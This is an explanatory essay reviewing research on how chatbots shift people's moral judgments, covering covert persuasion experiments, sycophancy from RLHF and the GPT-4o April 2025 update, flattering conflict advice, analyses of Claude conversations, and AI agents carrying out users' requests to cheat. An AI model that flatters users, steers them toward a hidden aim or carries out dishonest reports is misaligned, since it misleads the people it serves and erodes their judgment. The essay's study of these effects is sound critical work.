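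People convinced by a good argument have more reason to endorse their change of mind than people who just went along. But the quality of an argument seems to have surprisingly little effect on whether it persuades. *Justification optional* describes an experiment with 1,269 people, who accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true of advice they believed came from a human. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, also found that good reasons added nothing, although plainly absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive.

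Krügel and colleagues recommended that chatbots decline to take a side on moral questions and, ideally, set out the arguments for both sides. This would stop chatbots from giving arbitrary verdicts. But the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment refused to take a side, and their users' priorities still changed.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Trolley experiments usually end a few minutes after the advice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up two weeks later. The analysis covered 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who read about eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved.

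Participants had a five-minute chat with a chatbot after each rating. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's mind. It was told to lower ratings above 5, raise ratings below 5, and pick a direction at random for ratings of exactly 5. It used questions and comparisons to bring up points such as the pressure the manager was under or the harm to other staff, and it did not reveal its aim. For the other four acts, a control chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight acts once more two weeks later.

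| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the chatbot's direction both times and stayed there, while ratings in the control condition didn't change significantly. The strictness group is smaller because many participants didn't rate any act low enough for the chatbot to push the rating up.

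Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but the ratings don't establish this. Someone can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it, and it is unclear what "convincing" meant to participants who had just been chatting about cats. Krügel and colleagues tested awareness more directly by asking people what they would have decided without advice.

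Participants' punishment ratings moved much less. They shifted slightly just after the chat, but two weeks later there was no overall difference from the control condition. If the chats had changed people's moral values, as the title claims, those who came to see an act as less immoral would probably also have wanted a lighter punishment for it. The results fit the narrower conclusion that the chats changed how participants judged particular cases.

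### Persuasion or regression to the mean

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is also what tends to happen to extreme ratings when nobody pushes them. Any single rating depends partly on chance, such as the person's mood or how they pictured the scene. A very high rating is likely to have had some luck pushing it up, and that luck probably won't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and for two ratings with the same average and spread, its expected size is:

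expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

Here m is the average rating and r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings. An r of 1 means that everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to the others, and an r of 0 means that the first rating doesn't help predict the second.

Suppose m is 5.6, close to the first ratings in the control condition, and r is 0.6 over two weeks. Ratings that started at 7.48 would then drop to about 6.7 on their own, and ratings that started at 3.19 would rise to about 4.2. The actual averages after two weeks were 6.81 and 4.67, so regression would account for all of the lasting leniency and about two-thirds of the lasting strictness. The value of 0.6 is an assumption, but it is plausible for a judgment that participants had 13 seconds to make.

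The flat average in the control condition doesn't rule this out, because it mixes high and low ratings, so the falls and rises would cancel out. Teng and colleagues' overall index of persuasion has the same problem. For acts the persuasive chatbot discussed, it counts any move toward the middle as success, but for the control acts it averages the rises and falls.

In their supplementary material, Teng and colleagues test for regression to the mean by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither set changed significantly over the few minutes of the chat, while the ratings the chatbot was trying to change did. This is good evidence that the immediate shift wasn't regression, which makes sense because people can remember a number they gave five minutes ago. But it doesn't show that it mattered which way the chatbot pushed. Five minutes of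 neutral discussion about the manager might also have led people to moderate an extreme rating, and the control chats can't rule this out because they were never about the acts.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, the control ratings that had started high fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. If the gap closed, the chatbot had only sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

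To settle this, the researchers would need to compare the total change from first rating to last with the change in control ratings that started equally high or low. They don't report that comparison. For the low ratings, the later changes in the persuaded and control sets did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), but only about 20 people contributed to that test.

Teng and colleagues also report that the effect grew over the two weeks. They contrast this with conformity to other people's opinions, which an earlier study found lasts no more than three days. They suggest that AI persuasion may be more durable because a chatbot can tailor its arguments precisely. But regression would also make the apparent effect grow with time, as people forgot their first answers.

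### Why one effect faded and the other seemed to last

If Teng and colleagues' effect did last, advocacy is one likely reason. A chatbot that argues for leniency gives people reasons they can remember and repeat to themselves. A chatbot that only helps them think may leave some considerations fresher in their minds than others, but this wears off. Rahman and colleagues favour this explanation of their own result. They also cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, without AI, that encouraged people to care more about others. Its effects on their values were still detectable four weeks later, so a change in reported values can last longer than a few minutes after an exercise designed to produce it.

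The two teams also measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same manager and the same relative each time, so participants could remember their earlier conclusion and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values just after participants had read a new dilemma, which brought its own considerations to mind. Their participants might still have given the job-seeker different advice two weeks later, and the Hong Kong participants might have judged a new case of favouritism as they would have before.

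The two experiments differed in both advocacy and the type of question, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference in results. Their samples and models also differed. A better design would have everyone discuss the same cases and randomly assign the chatbot to argue for leniency, argue for strictness or stay neutral. Regression to the mean would then affect all three groups equally. Two weeks later, the researchers could ask about the old cases, some new ones and the participants' general values.

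Even that experiment would cover only one conversation, and a month's use could have quite different effects. To find out whether the influence was a distortion, researchers would also need to show people how their answers had moved and ask whether they stood by the new ones. Rahman and colleagues did not do this, though they told participants at the end that the study was about shifts in their values and let them withdraw their data.

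## Flattery and the handing over of judgment

The chatbots in those experiments pushed people toward a different judgment, such as more leniency for the manager. A flattering chatbot can instead make someone surer of an opinion they already hold. People may find this harder to notice, because being told they are right doesn't feel like persuasion.

Training can produce sycophancy through a feedback loop. Users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the preference model learns to favour agreement, and the assistant trained on it agrees more. Its users become more confident, like it better and come back, and their ratings help train the next version.

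### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. As well as flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, since it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

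Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and a small trial, which suggested that users liked the new version. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

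This is the clearest public example of the loop, but the evidence is a company's account of its own mistake, written within a week. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and more recent data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial in separate tests, so nobody can tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How strongly people reward agreement

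*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human ratings to test whether people generally prefer flattery. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing with a true statement isn't flattery.

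In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two of the sets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

The sets differed most on moral and personal claims that the grader judged invalid. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. Among crowdworkers who only played the part of a user, the margin was 3 points. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study diverse values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. People may want agreement more when the claim is their own, but this is a guess, because the sets also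 differ in who took part and what they discussed.

A weak preference in people's choices can still produce a strong habit in a model. The 59% is close to the 60–40 split in the earlier example, where a perfect fit to people's choices led a model to flatter them 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that uses a preference model, amplifies a bias toward agreement if people's choices contain one, even with unlimited data. Predicting those choices better wouldn't remove the problem.

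### Agreement without user ratings

Developers also train assistants to show particular values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried this with fifteen values and eight openly available models. For each value, they took existing pairs of answers in which only one expressed it, and trained a model to prefer that answer.

Training on positive values made the models safer. But training on any of the fifteen values, which included deception and violence, made them sound more human and become more validating and sycophantic. The models may have picked up a friendly, agreeable style that the training answers shared whatever value they expressed. Kindness may explain part of the effect, since a model trained for empathy may avoid upsetting anyone, but it can't explain why training on deception or violence also made models more sycophantic.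 The labels were also unreliable for some values. Human checkers found empathy in only 38% of the answers they sampled from the empathy set, perhaps because they expect any chatbot to be polite and understanding.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related method, in which an AI judge grades answers according to a written description of a value. They trained a small model this way, using values picked because they were likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the description stressed the value than when it played the value down. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

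Personal information had a larger effect and required no further training. Across 14 models, putting a description of the user just before their question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Knowing more about a user could help an assistant give better advice, but it also gives the assistant more to agree with.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

The loop matters more if flattery changes what people do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

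One person posted about hanging their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The human approval rate for these posts was zero only because Cheng and colleagues had selected posts that the forum condemned. Friends might have judged the posters less harshly than strangers on Reddit did. But the models also endorsed an average of 47% of a separate set of harmful or dishonest actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

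Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they were the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things. The table shows how the average ratings of people who got flattering advice differed from those of people who got critical advice.

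| Conflict | Felt in the right | Willing to repair things |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own, in a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering advice.

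People rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Giving the replies a warm, human-like tone did not change their effect on people's judgments. People trusted the replies more when told that a human had written them, but this had no detectable effect on the replies' influence.

The experiments had no neutral advice for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as mild approval. So the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. This matters most for the live chats, because nobody had established who was right in those conflicts. Some participants may have had good reason to feel in the right, and the disapproving replies may have led them to apologize unnecessarily.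 In the imagined conflicts, the forum had at least reached a verdict, but no real friendship was at stake for participants.

Flattered participants may have cared about fairness and the other person as much as ever, but wrongly concluded that they had been fair. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which participants would have needed to consider to notice the mistake. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". A person who wanted an impartial opinion could therefore get their own opinion back, believe it was impartial, and act against a value they still held.

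### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland. Or the person might know about its endangered species, but give in to pressure in the conversation to put economic needs first. Or the person might want to save the forest, but have no time to write a public comment and send an AI-written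 one that fails to express their view.

A conversation rarely contains enough information to tell what someone values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rated the potential for each of these things, on a four-level scale from none to severe.

| Potential for | Meaning | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could give the user false beliefs | It validates questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or makes things up |
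| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | They regularly ask things like "tell me if I'm a good person" | They rely on its moral judgment systematically |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | They repeatedly ask what to do about some significant matters | They hand over many decisions in different parts of life |

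This use of "distortion" is broader than the one here, since a false belief about a forest can leave someone's values unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily with severe potential for reality distortion.

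Including moderate cases, at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The figure was about 5% for health and wellness, and also for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations and where people seldom need advice about their lives.

Flattery was the main way Claude could distort users' beliefs. It often validated what users already suspected, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and they built on its answer. It rarely invented falsehoods. In conversations about romantic relationships, users kept asking questions like "am I wrong", and Claude labelled their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Others had Claude write their messages to someone they were attracted to and tell them when to send them, then came back for the next one. Some depended on it for much smaller decisions, such as "should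 I shower or eat first".

Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of someone adopting a value judgment that wasn't their own.

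### What users gave a thumbs-up

Sharma and colleagues also analysed over 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more approval than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's scripts or adopted its value judgments against their own values.

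The ratings don't clearly show that people like handing over their judgment until they see the results. The low ratings are weak evidence because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who write that they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The high ratings are ambiguous. Someone may give a message a thumbs-up just because it is well written, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that first asked what they wanted to say.

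Users' approval doesn't automatically carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the best answer to each prompt using one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This made little difference to how often the chosen answer was disempowering, as the preference model neither strongly rewarded such answers nor discouraged them. At least for this model and these artificial prompts, the feedback loop between approval and training was weaker than users' ratings would suggest.

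The transcripts have more basic limits. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether a user later asked a friend, rewrote the message or never sent it. They could detect regret only if the user came back and expressed it in the same conversation. So finding no adopted value judgments doesn't show that there were none, and people who have taken on someone else's values may not realize it.

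Claude Opus 4.5 graded the cases. In over 95% of those the researchers checked, its grade was within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a grade could be that close and still call a mild case moderate. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year. This could reflect changes in the model, in what people were willing to confide, or in who left a rating.

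Above all, a transcript shows that someone asked for a judgment, but not how they used the answer. Someone who asks "Was I rude to her?" may have stopped thinking for themselves, or may have thought about it all day and want a second opinion. The classifier can use the rest of the conversation to guess which is more likely, but it can't compare Claude's answer with what the person would have concluded alone.

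### Cheating through a machine

The users Sharma and colleagues studied mostly handed over personal matters, and these users' own values were hard to observe. Researchers can observe a value more directly when they know what honest behaviour would look like. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people observe ten die rolls in private. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who reported a six every time got 60.

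Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

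In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half of those offered it did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to write "if it's a two, report a six". This explains why vaguer instructions led to more cheating. Honesty also fell among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. The explanation doesn't cover this result, because those people had to spell out the lie.

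The 15% figure probably understates how honest people were, because only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

When participants could write ordinary instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did so about equally often whether a human or an AI would carry out the instructions. In this die-roll task and a second task about declaring taxes, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Köbis and colleagues report that the AI models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task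 and 60% in the tax task. Newer models may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting after the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while ordinary reminders about honesty worked less well.

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned people to the methods at random, so those who used the dial can't have been much less honest to begin with. They probably wanted both the money and a good opinion of themselves, like the gamblers who wanted both a large prize and a safe bet, and the dial made it easier to have both. If a human agent had refused, they would have had to think about which they cared about more. After trying the tasks, 74%, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do them personally in future. Some may have disliked what delegating let them do, and others may just have found it no easier than doing the tasks themselves.

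Delegation can encourage cooperation as well as selfishness, and human agents can make selfishness easier too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated their choices to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. It also describes an older experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away.

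### Losing practice at moral decisions

A person who hands over moral decisions for years might also become worse at making them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed this idea in 2015 as "moral deskilling". Machines had made the skills of machinists and artisans less valuable, and Vallor argued that technology could likewise take away the practice through which people learn to notice moral problems and handle them well. Technology could also help people build these skills, but Vallor thought market and cultural pressures did not favour this.

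Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, compares the problem to flying. Pilots leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot but keep practising takeoffs and landings so they can still manage if the autopilot fails. Most people likewise avoid stealing without thinking about it, but they need practice for harder situations, such as resisting pressure to do something wrong.

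There is little direct evidence that AI has this effect. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most publications on moral deskilling are conceptual or narrative. The Reddit letters, the Claude transcripts and the die rolls don't show whether people's moral judgment got worse over time. A person who has Claude draft every apology may lose the ability to write one, or may learn from good examples.

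Losing a skill isn't always harmful, either. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who replaced navigating by the stars with GPS were not disempowered. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) accepts this for skills like mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually matter little. But language models are less reliable, and people use them more broadly, for reasoning, writing and emotional matters.

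Moral judgment also differs from navigation in that people need it to check the tool. A driver whose GPS is wrong will eventually notice that the road isn't there, but someone who no longer recognizes when they owe an apology won't notice when an assistant wrongly tells them they don't owe one.

### Choosing an adviser

Deferring to someone else's judgment can be a way of acting on one's own values. Someone who knows they get defensive after an argument might ask their level-headed sister what to do and follow her advice. They value being fair, and they rely on her because she is better at it when they are upset. Her judgment replaces theirs for the evening, but at their own request and for a reason they would still give a week later. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't disempowering in itself. Someone could rely on an AI in the same way, and if it gave good advice, they might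 act on their own values more often than they would alone.

This defence depends on why the person trusts the adviser. The sister is useful because she says when they are wrong, and they would stop asking her if she began to approve of everything. Cheng and colleagues' participants instead trusted a model more when it took their side. The earlier experiments on moral advice also found that giving good reasons for the advice made people no more likely to follow it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) suggests that people find a dilemma a burden and will take almost any advice for relief, which would make their relief a poor guide to whether the advice is good.

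So a person can sincerely want a wise adviser and still choose an agreeable one. They haven't really deferred to anyone then, because the flattering model repeats their first reaction and they treat it as a second opinion. A frank model would fit the sister's role better, but people would have to keep using it after it told them something unwelcome, and the ratings suggest that many would prefer not to.

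People might also use the time and attention they save to exercise judgment elsewhere. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes this possibility seriously but warns that a single skill could disappear if people always hand over the same task first. For many users, that task may be writing a difficult message to someone they have hurt. It is tedious and upsetting, so it is an obvious task to delegate, but it is also one of the few times people have to work out what the other person felt.

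## How repeated use changes what people want

Someone who has an assistant write one difficult message may well use it for the next. They might return because they liked the result, but people also return to things they no longer enjoy. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel drawn to the slot machines every evening while getting less and less pleasure from them. A milder case is someone who scrolls on their phone for an hour, then wishes they had gone to sleep.

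If wanting can grow while liking shrinks, people may use a chatbot more often but enjoy it less. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour could then mistake the extra visits for a sign that the chatbot was getting better. A rating after one conversation would miss the change too, because it measures only how much people like the chatbot at the start.

### A month with a friendly or reserved model

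In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to a relationship-seeking AI. They needed precise control over how friendly the model was. Written instructions to be friendly or formal didn't provide this, because in tests a model with such instructions changed its manner when a user asked it to.

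They adjusted the model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a further list, called a steering vector, using pairs of answers in which one sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They then changed the activations in one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

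The study used five values of λ, a setting that ranges from −1 to +1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it joked, disclosed things about itself, and claimed to have feelings and experiences.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these settings. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the rest debated UK policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations, though this made little difference to most results. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons between settings.

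After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions (those with λ above zero) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the reserved ones (those with λ below zero). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The friendly versions' engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while the reserved versions' ratings rose by 0.19. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

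A developer who relied on first-session ratings would therefore have overestimated the advantage of friendliness, although the friendly versions were still ahead at the end. People liked a friendliness setting of +0.5 best and found +1 less appealing. The median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28 on the researchers' measure.

Attachment changed differently from liking. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. These ratings averaged 6 points higher for the friendly versions. They also rose by about 2 points a week across all the settings, and slightly faster for the friendly versions. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by their model, and this decline was faster with the friendly versions.

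At the end of the study, people who had used a friendly version of the AI said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The difference was 5.8 points out of 100, after adjusting for their answers before the study. A single session had no detectable effect on this.

### Sadness and wanting

Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged. Their evidence that liking changed is strong, because participants rated their model 20 times, but their evidence about wanting is weaker, because the main measure was sadness. Someone can be sad to finish a long novel without wanting to read it again. The average rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The prospect of losing it may have made them value it more, as may also have happened with the withdrawals of Replika's role-play and GPT-4o.

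Attendance doesn't measure how much people wanted the conversations, because the researchers paid them for their time. Another measure did require unpaid time. At the end, the researchers said they would shut down the servers, and participants could either leave or stay to say goodbye to their AI. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But overall, people who had used friendly versions said goodbye about as often as those who had used reserved ones, so the extra goodbyes may have had more to do with how long people had known their AI than with how friendly it was.

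The answers about future companionship come closest to measuring what people want, because they concern what people would seek out. But they measure only intentions, and nobody checked whether participants acted on them.

Some of the effect may also come from flattery. On a standard test, the steering vector raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. Participants experienced a slightly narrower range of λ. A person who missed their friendly model may have missed its jokes and questions about their day, or being told they were right.

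### One more person in 23

An average can hide people who responded in opposite ways, so the researchers also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, again using sadness as the measure of wanting. The table shows how participants divided.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45% | 23% |
| Wanting fell | 14% | 18% |

The largest group grew fonder of their AI and sadder to leave it. The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23% who wanted it more while liking it less.

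To express how much friendliness added to this risk, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who would have to be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number was 23 for friendly versions compared with reserved ones. The reported odds imply that about 25% of people with a friendly version showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with a reserved one. The gap is roughly 4.3 percentage points, and 1/0.043 is about 23. So if 23 people used a friendly version, about six would show the pattern, compared with about five if the same people had used a reserved version.

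The number was also 23 when emotional conversations were compared with policy debates. It fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed their emotions with a friendly model and people who debated policy with a reserved one. The risks in these two groups were roughly 27% and 18%. Discussing emotions with a friendly model is the most like real AI companionship, so 11 is probably the more relevant figure for companion apps.

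Both figures depend on a broad definition of harm. The classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose liking fell by a point counts the same as someone who came to dread the conversations. It also does not include whether people lost sleep or saw less of their friends. Since everyone in the study used an AI, neither number measures the risk of using one compared with not using one.

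### Wellbeing and belief in conscious AI

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and found no detectable benefit from friendly versions over reserved ones. Friendly versions did put people in a slightly better mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

People who discussed their emotions ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations did not necessarily harm them, since their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, while the policy debaters' was slightly better. The researchers suggest that people may have missed out on a benefit by spending the time on their feelings. That suggestion relies on a comparison between two groups that weren't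 randomized, and it is not obvious why debating UK policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who talked to a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after the chats than before, but the drop got smaller as the days passed. The chats may have become less comforting, or participants may have had less loneliness to relieve, since their loneliness also declined over the week.

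The month also affected what people believed about AI. Participants who had used a friendly version scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on questions about whether AI is really conscious and can feel things such as pleasure and pain, and 11 points higher on whether AI *seems* conscious. The difference in belief that AI is really conscious did not appear after a single session.

Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. The researchers measured these beliefs only at the end, so the gap could come from friendly models raising belief in AI consciousness, reserved models lowering it, or both. The friendly versions also claimed to have emotions and experiences, and some people may have believed them. The finding is compatible with the American surveys, in which belief in sentient AI barely changed over five years. A difference of a few points on a scale of 100 would seldom change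 someone's answer from "no" to "yes", and most assistants don't spend a month telling people that they have feelings.

### Whom people choose next time

Unlike Kirk and colleagues, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between an AI and a person, in two laboratory experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human listeners and AIs had the same instructions to be supportive, and participants knew which they were talking to.

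People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had initially asked for an AI. They were much more likely to choose an AI next time if they had just been assigned one. Of those assigned an AI, 70.1% chose an AI over a human stranger for their next emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those assigned a human.

Most participants had wanted an AI from the beginning, and five minutes with one barely changed that. Among the people in this analysis, 68% of those assigned an AI had chosen one before the chat, and 70.1% chose one afterwards. Among those assigned a human, the share choosing an AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the two groups after the chat therefore came from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do it again.

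Only the later question specified a "human stranger", but this difference in wording can't explain the fall, because people assigned an AI answered the same questions and their choices barely changed. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because participants who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got an AI instead, and the researchers excluded more of the human chats for dropouts, technical trouble or too few messages. They report that including everyone who had a conversation made little difference.

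Changes in participants' beliefs help explain their choices. People had expected a human stranger to be judgmental, but those who talked to one rated the stranger 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to an AI found it about 1.1 points more emotionally supportive than they had expected. After talking to an AI, even people who had wanted a human rated AI support as highly as people who had wanted an AI had rated it before their chat.

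### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

A choice made minutes after a conversation may not last. Shi and colleagues therefore ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The personal prompts included a request for help reflecting on what the user was most grateful for, and the non-personal prompts included a question about how historical events had shaped modern technology.

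Before and after the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both a chatbot and a human. Across all groups, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The table shows how the results varied by topic.

| Daily conversations | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
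|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group serves as a control, since its members also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same survey. Their choices hardly changed, so familiarity with the product alone, or the passing of a month, probably didn't cause the shift. The shift seems to have required some experience of discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, which the open-ended group got without being told to.

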